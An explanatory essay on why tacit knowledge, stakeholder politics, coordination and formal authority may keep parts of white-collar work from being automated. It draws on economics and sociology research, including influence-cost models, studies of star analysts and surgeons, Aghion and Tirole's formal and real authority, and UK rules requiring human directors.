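# Tacit knowledge and stakeholder politics in white-collar work, and why they resist automation

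## What professional work includes besides analysis

White-collar or professional work is paid work that deals mainly with information rather than materials, such as accounting, law, consulting, engineering design and management. Much of it ends in a deliverable, a finished product that one person can hand over and another can judge, such as a report, a financial model or a piece of code. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become very good at producing deliverables, especially large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can write prose and code. They have been slower to take on the rest of professional work, which includes using knowledge nobody wrote down, dealing with colleagues who want different outcomes, and coordinating many people's work. Economists and sociologists disagree about why this gap exists and how long it will last.

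A hypothetical company sells office furniture through a northern and a southern sales office. The sales director asks an analyst whether to merge them. The analyst collects figures on revenue, rent, salaries and travel, builds a spreadsheet model that compares the cost of two offices with the cost of one, and writes a ten-page report with a recommendation. The data, model and report make up the deliverable, and a stranger could check the arithmetic a year later.

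The analyst also needs to know things that aren't in these files. The northern office's sales look better than they are because its staff record a renewed contract as a new sale and the southern staff don't. The southern manager will object to a merger, and the head of finance usually listens to him. Last spring the director promised the northern manager that her team would stay together. If the merger goes ahead, the personnel department has to issue new contracts before the IT department joins the two customer databases, or salespeople will call each other's customers for some weeks. A recommendation that ignores all this can follow correctly from the files and still never be carried out. The director may also have chosen the merger before asking for the report, and before anyone had compared the alternatives.

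### Tacit and codified knowledge

Codified knowledge is written down so that others can use it without help from the person who had it. Examples are the company's price list and the accounting rules the analyst applies. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example that even thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill.

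Much of the dispute about automation depends on whether tacit knowledge simply has not been written down or cannot be. In *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, the economist Pedro Serôdio argues that some knowledge stays unwritten only because writing it down would cost more than it is worth, while other knowledge depends on perception or judgement in context and resists being broken down into rules.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent decades studying how scientists pass skills to one another, distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

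Relational tacit knowledge is what people could tell but don't. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". His standard example, retold in Collins and Thorne's *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), is the TEA-laser, a gas laser that physicists were learning to build in the early 1970s. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it, and the laser failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept one connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential, but a builder could copy the habit without knowing why it worked. The knowledge stopped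 being tacit later, once the physicists understood the reason and wrote it down.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. For example, people can balance on a bicycle but cannot describe how they do it. Collins thinks science could in principle explain this kind of knowledge too.

Collective tacit knowledge is what a person acquires by living in a group. Collins holds that it belongs to the society rather than to any single member. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of his book, centres on this claim. In one experiment, Collins sent a small group of physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the accepted design of gravitational-wave detectors. One reader granted that it was "professionally done", but they all chose not to follow it up because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style seemed wrong, and their field had stopped taking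 that line of attack seriously. One of them admitted the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". It would be hard to turn such judgements into a rule, since a rule strict enough to exclude this paper would also exclude most new ideas. Collins says that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

In practice, the kinds of tacit knowledge are mixed together, and they feel the same to a newcomer because people learn all of them by spending time with those who have them. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but judging whether a loaf is good enough depends on knowing what a community expects of bread.

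Office work uses a lot of relational knowledge but little somatic knowledge, though a person who notices a meeting turning unfriendly is perhaps using some. One sentence in an email could explain that the northern office counts renewals as new sales, and another could describe the director's promise. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for using AI to share know-how inside firms, lists the usual reasons why nobody sends that email. Staff are too busy to put what they know into words. Remote and technical workplaces offer few of the informal conversations in which people used to share such things. Some people also hide what they know on purpose. The research that *Hivemind* cites finds that this is widespread and that competition between colleagues is one cause.

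An analyst needs collective knowledge to judge how a company takes bad news, or whether a manager's "let's think about it" means no. Serôdio's office example is recognizing that it is the wrong moment to give a line manager bad news, because another problem already has the manager's full attention. The prospects for automation depend heavily on how much of an office's unwritten knowledge is relational and how much is collective. If nearly all of it is relational, the obstacle is that nobody has bothered to say it, and a machine that reads the mail and listens to the meetings might pick it up. If much of it is collective, recording everything may not be enough.

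### Stakeholders, politics and coordination

Besides knowing things, the analyst must deal with stakeholders, the people whose interests a decision affects and who can help, delay or block it. Both office managers and the head of finance are stakeholders in the merger. A customer who would have to drive further to a showroom is also affected, but counts as a stakeholder in this sense only if the company would notice the complaint.

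Organisational politics means trying to sway a decision through alliances, lobbying, bargaining or control of information, beyond arguing its merits. A company's southern manager may have a good argument that a merger would lose customers. He is arguing the merits if he says so at the meeting, but he is engaging in politics if he rings the head of finance the night before to line up support, or withholds a customer survey that favours the merger. People with good arguments use these tactics too, so calling something politics doesn't imply that the person is wrong.

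Coordination is making several people's actions fit together, including agreeing who does what and when. Unlike politics, it stays difficult even when everyone wants the same thing. The personnel and IT departments may both support the merger and still make it fail by acting in the wrong order.

Politics and coordination depend on standing as well as tacit knowledge. Suppose the analyst learns about the director's promise and concludes that the director should break it. An analyst two levels down probably couldn't persuade the director, but the head of finance might, even if both had the same information and intelligence. Some people therefore think the obstacle to automating this part of work is a lack of standing rather than skill.

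### Tasks and jobs

Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's ability to perform tasks. Building the spreadsheet is a task, and so is finding out what the southern manager will accept. A job is the set of tasks that one person does, and a machine can take over a task without taking over the job.

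Radiology is the usual example of a profession that involves more than analysis. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, the economist Luis Garicano argues that Hinton mistook one task for the whole job. He cites a small 2013 study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time looking at scans and the rest with patients, trainees and other medical staff.

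How far the distinction protects workers depends on how closely the tasks in their jobs are linked. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) point out that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, and they distinguish weak bundles of tasks from strong ones. In a weak bundle, an employer can give one task to a machine and leave the worker a narrower job. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be separated, so AI improves the worker's performance without replacing the worker. According to Princeton's summary of Garicano's work, tasks might stay bundled because people need to synchronise their actions, because doing one task teaches something useful for another, or because an employer can only measure the results together.

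The merger analyst's tasks could form a weak or a strong bundle. The bundle is weak if a colleague can ask around for an afternoon and give a machine a list of warnings about the data, because the spreadsheet task then separates easily from the rest. It is stronger if only the person who built the model would notice that the northern figures look odd, and so know what to ask.

### Why economists expected tacit tasks to resist computers

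For most of the history of computing, programmers had to write out the steps they wanted a computer to follow. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built a theory of the labour market on this fact. Their model of a computer was the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, so a routine task could still be interesting or difficult. They classed bookkeeping as routine but not driving through city traffic, because nobody could write down the rules for driving in traffic.

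From this they predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in the others. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the prediction. They scored jobs by their task content and ranked the scores against the 1960 distribution. By 1998 the average for nonroutine interactive tasks, which involve managing or persuading people, had risen from the 50th percentile to the 62nd, while the average for routine cognitive tasks had fallen to the 44th. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. They acknowledged that this is evidence about the computers of that period. In a footnote they mentioned pattern-recognising software such as neural networks, and judged that it had so far played little part.

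In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) named this obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox. People do many things without being able to state the rules they follow, and engineers cannot program rules that nobody can state. Autor's examples range from breaking an egg over a bowl to writing a persuasive paragraph.

The theory classed both analysis and office politics as nonroutine work. The 2003 paper's list of nonroutine tasks includes forming hypotheses and legal writing, as well as persuading, selling and managing others. According to the theory, all of these should have resisted computerization.

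### Software that learns from examples

Engineers have changed how they make software, a change Autor anticipated in 2014 and explained with the problem of recognising a chair. A programmer who writes rules might require legs, a seat and a back, but that excludes stools. Dropping the back lets in tables. A child can recognise a chair without being able to say how. In machine learning, engineers give a program a very large number of labelled pictures instead of rules, and it works out statistically which features make an object likely to be a chair. Autor noted the irony that programmers can't learn from the finished program how it recognises a chair either.

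In 2014 Autor doubted how far machine learning could overcome Polanyi's paradox, that people know more than they can explain. A program trained only on pictures of chairs, for example, might never learn that chairs are for sitting on. Some computer scientists he cited expected such systems to be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. Autor also described an older way around the paradox, which is to change the work so that it no longer needs the human ability. Amazon's warehouse robots could not pick goods off shelves, so the company had them carry whole shelves to human pickers. Autor and colleagues similarly observed in 2003 that cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work without verifying signatures or making polite conversation.

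Doubts about automating writing and analysis have not held up well. Language models now do some tasks on the 2003 list of nonroutine tasks. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides, summarises an early experiment in which Noy and Zhang gave some of 453 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks typical of their occupations. With access, average time fell from 27 minutes to 17, and graders' quality scores rose by 18 percent. Most participants with access submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing.

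Learned software depends much less on whether a programmer can state the rules than on whether examples exist and the system can access them. Analysis meets both conditions, because there are vast numbers of finished reports, contracts and programs, and many of them are in the text on which models train. The director's promise to the northern manager is not in that text. Collins and Thorne make the same point about science, where experts build their tacit knowledge largely through conversations within closed groups that don't include language models.

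That argument shows more convincingly that models lack access to tacit knowledge than that they couldn't learn it, and Collins and Thorne partly concede this. They can imagine placing a model that handles speech inside a group of physicists, though they think it would still lack the long general apprenticeship that comes before joining. A company could do something similar more easily by recording its own meetings. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) also reports a finding by Cho and colleagues that suggests models can recover unwritten knowledge from what experts do.

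There are three views on what will happen to the unwritten, political and coordinating parts of professional work. The first is that people will keep doing them, because they depend on local knowledge and relationships that AI cannot acquire. The second is that AI may well acquire the skill, but organisations will still want a person with the authority to decide and answer for the result. The third is that AI will learn these parts as it learned analysis, or that firms will reorganise so that they need much less of them.

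## The view that these parts of the work will stay with people

The fullest recent case for this view is *Messy Jobs* (2026), a book in which Garicano, Li and Wu argue that machines struggle with judgement, coordination, accountability, tacit knowledge and human relationships, and that these will shape the future of work. Garicano calls a job messy when its output comes from many different tasks that affect each other. His example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), is the head of engineering at a manufacturing plant. She decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them. She negotiates her plans with workers and superiors, and finds the resources to carry them out. Garicano grants that AI has turned codified knowledge, such as textbooks, proofs and programming syntax, into a commodity, but he thinks it has little contact with the local knowledge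 that creates much more of the value in her job.

Some people who work with companies' software reach a similar conclusion. *Every emerging tech has to yield to the Muck Layer*, a blog post by Load Bearing Tech, argues that a layer of office politics, gut feeling and unclear standards of success protects most knowledge jobs from pure automation.

In *May Your Job Be Messy*, the journalist Peter Coy describes a messy job more loosely, as the kind of job that AI does badly. That would make the claim true by definition. With Garicano's wording, somebody could refute the claim by showing that an AI system does well at a job whose tasks all affect each other.

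The case has several parts, and some could fail while others stand.

### Knowledge that is not worth writing down

A company has good reason to leave much of what its staff know unwritten, because local knowledge often has few users and soon goes out of date. Suppose it would take an hour to write and check a note explaining that the northern sales office counts renewed contracts as new sales, and that the note would save each reader ten minutes. Six people would have to read it to make up for the hour. If only two will need it before the office changes its method, it isn't worth writing.

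Serôdio explains the same trade-off with sourdough bread. A recipe leaves out the humidity of the kitchen, the temperature of the water and the microbes in a particular starter. Its author could include more of these details, but each one takes effort to write down and makes the recipe more work to follow.

Firms make a similar calculation about old software. Falltide's *Friction, or, Why AI Will Not Replace White-Collar Jobs* describes corporate systems as a mass of programs and spreadsheets that different people put together over many years. Hiring people who can deal with the quirks is often cheaper than replacing the systems, so employees end up connecting them. Much administrative work also consists of handling exceptions, and a machine that took it over would have to notice when the normal procedure had failed and find a way around it.

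In *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity* (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explain that nobody can foresee every circumstance a contract might have to cover, and that it is often cheaper to respond when a need arises than to plan for all of them. Adding finer distinctions can make things worse, because more events then fall where two clauses overlap. A manager writing instructions for an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with limited supervision, faces much the same difficulty.

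Semiconductor plants are Serôdio's most valuable example. When a chip maker moves a process to a new plant with identical equipment and written procedures, the share of usable chips can start tens of percentage points lower. Serôdio attributes the gap to what experienced engineers have learned from hundreds of failures, such as which pattern of defects on a silicon wafer points to contamination. No competitor can hire this knowledge away, since no single person has all of it. The example is suggestive, but Serôdio cites no study that separates the effect of the engineers' knowledge from that of small physical differences between plants.

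Serôdio also cites an argument by the economists Cowan, David and Foray that writing down more knowledge makes tacit skill more valuable. As databases and manuals multiply, someone has to judge which parts apply to the case at hand. A larger medical literature, for instance, doesn't reduce the need for clinical judgement.

All this depends on how much work it takes to write things down and use the notes, which can change. Software that transcribes meetings and drafts notes makes writing things down much easier, and software that reads a thousand notes in a minute makes them easier to use. But Collins's point that people may not realise what somebody else needs to hear still applies. The northern staff may not think to explain how they count renewals, because they assume everyone counts that way.

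### Why better analysis does not stop people shading the facts

The southern manager in the merger example knows which customers would leave if his office closed, but he also wants it to stay open. In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, Milgrom and Roberts (1988) built a theory on this combination of knowledge and self-interest. Influence activities are the time, effort and ingenuity that members of an organisation spend trying to sway its decision makers. They include organisational politics and much honest argument.

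Milgrom and Roberts begin by assuming that only people with a personal stake in a decision have direct access to the information needed to make it. Milgrom (1988) explains in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* that employees have this stake because changing jobs is costly and their contracts usually don't compensate them for what their employer decides after hiring them. If they could move to an equally good job at no cost, they would care much less about whether their office closed.

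Someone who has both the information and a stake in the outcome has a reason to manipulate what he gathers and passes on. The southern manager can do this without lying, by spending a week documenting the customers who would leave and no time on those who would stay.

A boss can't credibly promise to ignore lobbying. In their 1990 chapter, Milgrom and Roberts explain why, using the example of a promotion. A boss who wants hard work would like to promise the post to her most productive employee. But by the time she chooses, the work is done, and she would rather promote whoever looks best qualified for the new post. Her staff foresee this and spend part of the year polishing their credentials. The same thing happens with any decision on which the boss keeps some discretion. She will want to use the information that reaches her, so someone will have a reason to shape it.

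The organisation loses the time that people spend lobbying, and it makes worse decisions when the boss can't correct for the distorted information. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the armed forces for information about military spending and can't separate rivalry between the services, personal ambition and real concern for national security. Organisations also adopt rules that would otherwise look foolish, such as promotion by seniority, because lobbying can't change a date of hire. In the 1988 model, a well-designed organisation first restricts who takes part in decisions and changes the criteria to favour productive work. As a last resort, it pays people to stop lobbying.

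A shrewd boss might simply allow for the bias. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, shows why that doesn't end the lobbying. In his model the decision maker sees a figure made up of the truth, whatever the interested manager has added, and random error. The manager adds to the figure until a little more would cost him as much as it gained. For a single decision that somebody else controls, this gives:

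exaggeration = stake × disagreement × weight

The stake is how much the manager cares about the decision. The disagreement is the gap between what he and the decision maker would choose if they had the same facts. The weight, between 0 and 1, is how much the decision maker relies on the new figure instead of what she already believed.

Suppose the sales director expects the south to need about 20 salespeople, and gives a new workload estimate and her own expectation equal weights of 0.5. The southern manager always wants two more people than she does, and his stake is 1. He inflates the estimate by 1 × 2 × 0.5, or one person. The director expects this, so when the estimate comes in at 25 she reads it as 24 and settles on 22, halfway between 24 and 20. The exaggeration gains him nothing, but she would have read an honest 24 as 23 and settled on 21.5. So he keeps exaggerating even though she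 corrects for it, and the company loses the hours he spends on it.

Now suppose an AI system extracts so much more information from the same reports that the director raises the weight to 0.9. The exaggeration rises to 1.8, and the waste, which grows with the square of the exaggeration in Powell's model, more than triples. Her decisions also improve because the corrected estimate is closer to the truth, so the company may still be better off overall, even though lobbying increases.

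There is some evidence that this happens beyond the formal models. Corgnet, Martin and Ndodjang ran a laboratory test in which participants could try to influence managers' decisions about rewards. This lobbying was widespread and significantly lowered performance, because the participants in charge offered weaker incentives when others could lobby them. Equal pay worked better when they could than when they couldn't, which fits the idea that firms adopt apparently wasteful pay rules to discourage lobbying. Powell recounts that after IBM took decisions away from its personal computer division in 1984, the division's head began spending several days a week at headquarters in New York State, seeking approvals and handling internal politics, while others ran the offices in Florida.

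How much of this applies to AI depends on whether the needed information still comes only through people with a stake, as the 1988 argument assumes. An AI system that reads the sales database directly doesn't have to ask the southern manager for his figures. That would weaken the mechanism considerably for anything the company records automatically. But people also shape records as they make them. In one of Powell's examples, a manager who wants a particular marketing campaign changes the wording of the questions for a consumer focus group. A system analysing the answers would be using data the manager had already skewed.

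### Expectations that let people act together

Coordination can fail even among people who have the same facts and reason perfectly. Milgrom and Roberts illustrate this with a game devised by John Nash. Two people have a dollar to divide, and each names a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything.

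Any division of the dollar is stable once both players expect it. Someone who is sure that the other player will demand 70 cents does best to ask for 30. It is also stable for both to demand the whole dollar, because neither can gain by changing alone. In practice most people would ask for 50 cents, since an equal split is the obvious answer, which economists call a focal point. Milgrom and Roberts observe that most real bargains have no focal point, or have many, which is just as bad.

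Greater intelligence doesn't help much here, because the best demand depends on what the other player will do, which depends on what that player expects. Colleagues who have worked together for years can often tell from memory what to expect of each other. They know that the south gets first choice of delivery dates in December, and that when the finance department asks for something by Friday it will accept it on Monday. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whom Serôdio cites, built a theory of firms around such routines, which are persistent, partly tacit patterns of behaviour that other firms find hard to copy.

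In Milgrom and Roberts's game, adding a second seller also prevents almost all the failures, because the two sellers undercut each other. But the sales director can't turn to a rival personnel department if her own falls out with IT over the order of steps in the merger.

Staff also expect their superiors to leave some things alone, and these expectations can disappear quickly. In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said that the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone". Within a year Houston had lost 34 percent of its management, 25 percent of its exploration staff and 19 percent of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a distinct unit. Milgrom and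 Roberts think the most likely explanation is that executives intervened too much, partly through misjudgement and partly because people in other divisions may have envied Houston's pay. Houston's staff had no reason to believe that people with the power to intervene would refrain from using it, although a written agreement would not have been hard to draft.

This argument is weaker for coordination in the narrow sense, where people's interests agree. If personnel and IT only want to know who goes first, any schedule that everybody reads will do, whether a person or a program wrote it. Shared history matters more when each side prefers a different order and has to believe that the other will give way next time.

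### Why the tasks are hard to separate

Each of these obstacles could be real without protecting a whole job. If the job is a weak bundle of tasks, an employer could give the analysis to a machine and keep a few people to talk to the southern manager. Garicano expects most jobs to hold together better than that. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), he asks why anyone would hire a person when AI can do the same task for less. Part of his answer appears in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of his talk in a Princeton webinar series. He describes an autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can complete the work alone, which is higher for messier jobs. Below it, AI only assists the worker, as cruise control assists a driver.

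He expects AI to cross the threshold quickly where tasks are clean and easy to check, which he thinks describes only a few percent of jobs. He places most careers in the "messy middle", where thinking is bundled with social, physical and relational tasks. He puts jobs that rest on authority in a separate tier, more because of responsibility than ability.

Outside parties can make work messy as well. In an interview with Garicano, the political scientist Yascha Mounk credited him with observing that the obstacles to building more houses are planning approval, zoning law and neighbours who worry about how the area will change, rather than a lack of building skill. Producing architectural drawings faster would do little to remove these obstacles.

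Earlier automation shows that keeping the rest of a job is good for a worker only if the rest is hard to do. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) retells a comparison by David Autor and Neil Thompson of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both used to spend a lot of time spotting discrepancies, compiling tables and doing arithmetic, until computers took over those tasks. Wages then rose for accounting clerks, who kept the harder problems, and fell for inventory clerks, who lost the part of their work that had required the most skill.

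According to the webinar summary, Garicano sees unbundling as the real threat to workers. If AI lowers the cost of coordinating separate tasks, employers can split jobs that they used to keep whole, leaving little of the original jobs. In the model from *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), automation splits a job when the machine has standard interfaces, meaning that anybody can pass work to it and take work from it in a fixed form. When operating the machine requires knowledge of the surrounding work, automation tends to widen the job instead. In the model, keeping a bundle together can also preserve the senior job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. So even if people keep this work, far fewer of them may do it.

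### What it is worth to know one organisation

If local knowledge, relationships and shared habits matter, people should do worse when they change employers. Wall Street stock analysts are a good group in which to test this because those who change banks usually stay in the New York area, follow the same industry and serve the same clients, so mostly just the employer changes. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) studied 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks in the United States from 1988 to 1996. They counted as a star anyone ranked by *Institutional Investor* magazine, which asks money managers to score analysts on earnings estimates, stock selection, written reports, service and other criteria. Of the people they interviewed on Wall Street, 85 percent believed that an analyst's performance was independent of the bank.

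Judging by the rankings, 46 percent of the analysts did poorly in the year after a move. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and hadn't returned to its old level five years later.

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that the decline was greatest for analysts who went to firms with lesser capabilities and for those who moved alone. Analysts who went to less capable firms lost resources more than knowledge. One star who had left Merrill Lynch described spending three days trying to get information that an assistant there would have obtained in under an hour.

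Moves between banks of equal capability are a cleaner test of firm-specific knowledge, because the resources are similar and only the people, systems and habits are new. Analysts who made these moves did worse for two years and then caught up with analysts who had stayed put. Analysts who took colleagues with them showed no significant decline in the short or long term. Since they too had to learn about a new employer, this suggests that working relationships were a large part of what the others had left behind.

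Analysts don't move at random, which limits these comparisons. Many may leave at their peak, after which some decline is likely wherever they work, and those who can persuade a whole team to follow them may be unusually good. The rankings also partly measure how well a bank's sales staff keep an analyst in front of clients. Not all of the damage is a loss of knowledge. Groysberg and colleagues describe managers who resented the newcomer's pay, cut off information and refused to cooperate, which is close to what the influence-activities model predicts when a newcomer threatens other people's share of resources. They also found that the newcomer's group functioned worse. *Starstruck* (2018), a study of securities analysts between 1996 and 2007, hypothesizes that such losses occur because high-status newcomers drain more resources from their colleagues than they return in shared knowledge.

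Heart surgeons allow a tighter comparison, because many of them operate at several hospitals within a short period, so the same person can be observed in different organisations at nearly the same time. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, compared patients' death rates after adjusting for how ill the patients were. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly as the surgeon did more operations there, but doing more operations elsewhere did not significantly improve results at that hospital.

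The design holds general skill constant, so it isolates familiarity with one hospital. It doesn't show whether the benefit comes from knowing the equipment, the procedures or the nurses. Some of the causation could also run the other way, if doctors refer more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where that surgeon is already doing well. Surgery also depends heavily on bodily skill, while office work mostly doesn't.

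*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow inventors whose co-inventor had died young. Early deaths are useful to study because, unlike a job change, the survivor doesn't choose them. Eight years later, the survivors earned about 4 percent less than comparable inventors, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down by about 15 percent. The survivors still had their own skills, and the researchers ruled out disruption to the firm as the main cause. The effect came from teams that had worked closely together, which suggests that two people build up something over time that neither can use alone.

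Groysberg and colleagues also cite research on 2,086 mutual fund managers between 1992 and 1998, which attributed 30 percent of a fund's performance to the individual and 70 percent to the institution. These shares depend on the statistical model and probably don't carry over to other professions. Still, the studies of analysts, surgeons and inventors use different measures and different kinds of separation from workplaces or colleagues, and in each case performance that looked like personal talent depended on particular surroundings or people.

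### Whether only a person can know it

The main weakness of this evidence is that every study compares people who know an organisation or a colleague with people who don't. None includes a machine, and all the data predate large language models. The studies show that knowing a particular organisation is valuable, but not that only a human can know it.

The analysts' recovery is some evidence against the stronger claim. Those who moved between equal banks caught up by the third year, so an outsider can learn whatever they had been missing. Some of it was ordinary data, such as the sector figures that one analyst missed after leaving Merrill Lynch. A bank could give an AI system access to such figures on its first day. The studies don't show whether an AI system could learn the rest in two years, in an afternoon, or not at all.

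Current hiring can be read in the same two ways. The writer at Load Bearing Tech points out that the leading AI laboratories are employing more forward deployed engineers, who work with customers to make the models reliable in a particular business. He treats this as proof of the muck layer and compares it with the demand for implementation consultants in the 2010s. The hiring does show that AI systems still need help to pick up local knowledge. But an engineer who builds a company's quirks into its software also moves that knowledge out of people's heads, so the company may need less help the next time. The writer concedes that many researchers expect machines eventually to do all economically useful work, but after more than 200 hours on the question he doubts it.

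Of the arguments for this view, the one about the effort of writing things down seems the most vulnerable, because software can greatly reduce the effort of transcribing and reading. The argument about people's interests is stronger. A system that transcribes every meeting doesn't remove the southern manager's reasons for keeping quiet, and once he knows that the director's software is recording, he may save his important remarks for the car park. Garicano says in the Markus' Academy talk that without trust, people will refuse to share their private information. The analyst who hears about the director's promise to the northern manager probably hears it because someone expects her to be discreet. Staff might come to trust software in the same way. They might even confide more readily in a system that couldn't repeat what they said, although such a system would be of little use to a director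 who needed to know.

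## The view that the limit is authority, not skill

Suppose the furniture company gave the merger to an AI system that knew everything the analyst knew and could argue as well as the head of finance. Some people think it still couldn't do the director's job. Staff carry out the director's decisions because she is entitled to make them. The northern manager relied on her promise because she had the power to keep it and something to lose by breaking it. If the merger drives customers away, the board knows she is responsible.

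The economist Herbert Simon, quoted in Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), defined a worker as accepting a boss's authority when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does, within a range the worker finds acceptable. Other people have to grant this kind of authority, so an AI system doesn't gain it by becoming more skilful.

This view is harder to refute by building better models than a claim about tacit knowledge might be. But it is trivially true if authority just means the rights that the law and company rules now give to people, since an AI system has none of them. The view only matters much for automation if the person with the right to decide also controls what is decided.

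### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over the board, but the board may follow top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

Their model has a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects, or none. At the start the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. Each then investigates. The boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. More effort raises the probability, but both would rather avoid effort, and whoever fails learns nothing. If the subordinate has learned the facts, he recommends the project he likes best. If the boss has learned them, she picks her favourite whatever he recommends. If she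 hasn't, she approves his recommendation, because she expects to gain something from it and might do worse by choosing for herself.

Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

B is the profit from her favourite project. The congruence, α, is the share of that profit she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead.

Suppose the director gains B = 100 from her own choice when she learns the facts, and on average a share α = 0.8 of that from the analyst's choice when only the analyst learns them. If a human analyst learns the facts 60 percent of the time and the director half the time, she expects 50 + 24, or 74, and the analyst's choice goes through in 30 percent of cases. If an AI system that learns the facts 95 percent of the time replaces the analyst, and the director's own figure drops to 10 percent, she expects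 10 + 68.4, or 78.4, with less effort. The system's choice then goes through in about 86 percent of cases, although she could still overrule it in any of them.

She also has a reason to let her own chance of knowing the facts drop. In the model, each extra percentage point is worth (1 − αe) × B ÷ 100, which is 0.52 with the human analyst and 0.24 with the AI system. Checking is therefore worth less than half as much with the AI system.

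Aghion and Tirole find two main benefits in giving a subordinate the formal right to decide: he investigates harder when nobody can overrule him, and he is more willing to take the job on the terms offered. Neither benefit obviously applies to software, which presumably works just as hard when people can overrule it and doesn't ask for better terms. Under their model, a company therefore has little reason to give an AI system formal authority, but quite strong reasons to let it have real authority, meaning effective control over decisions.

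However, a boss who knows very little can still benefit from the right to say no if she uses it to demand evidence. In a variant that Aghion and Tirole describe in a footnote, one of the plausible projects would lose money. If the subordinate can prove which one it is, the boss can refuse to approve anything until he does.

### When a manager approves nearly everything

Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that shift real authority towards subordinates, and AI systems seem likely to strengthen two of them. One is overload, because a boss who oversees many activities has little time to learn about each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it a crucial question how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The other is urgency. Outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is finished usually have to accept it, and a manager who sees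 an AI system's proposal an hour before the deadline is in much the same position.

The system also influences decisions before anyone approves them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. If the merger system offers the sales director three ways of combining the two offices, she may never consider keeping both open with a shared warehouse.

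Control doesn't necessarily pass to the machine, though. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interest of its own in gaining authority, and that the gap between formal and actual control moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. Similarly, a boss who can't credibly promise to ignore lobbying could set a system to apply one promotion rule to everybody, but staff would still have to trust whoever can change its settings.

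A high approval rate is weak evidence of who is in control, because a director who had carefully checked every proposal and agreed with them all would also approve everything. People also don't always defer to AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made mock parole decisions with AI advice and agreed with it 59 percent of the time on average, or 57 percent when the advice came with explanations about fairness. The difference was not statistically significant. The only choices were to grant or deny parole, so random guesses would have matched the advice about half the time. But this comparison involved only 48 people, and a manager who has seen a system get its last 500 proposals right may defer much more.

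### Where the rules require a named person

Section 155 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to have at least one human director. According to an official note to the Act, another company may also be a director, but not the only one. An AI system isn't a legal person of any kind, so it can't be a director. In 2015 Parliament added section 156A, which requires every director to be human and makes any other appointment void, though ministers may allow exceptions. As of August 2026 that section was in force only for specified purposes.

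When an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's accounts, section 503 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires an individual, the senior statutory auditor, to sign the report in his own name on the firm's behalf. The previous Act, from 1985, had no such requirement, and Parliament added it to comply with a European directive. Under section 504, the signer must be eligible to act as the company's auditor, but signing brings him no civil liability he would not otherwise have. A client who lost money through a bad audit couldn't sue him merely for having signed. The requirement therefore does less to attach blame than it appears to, though it may still make him more careful, since his colleagues and regulators can see whose work it was.

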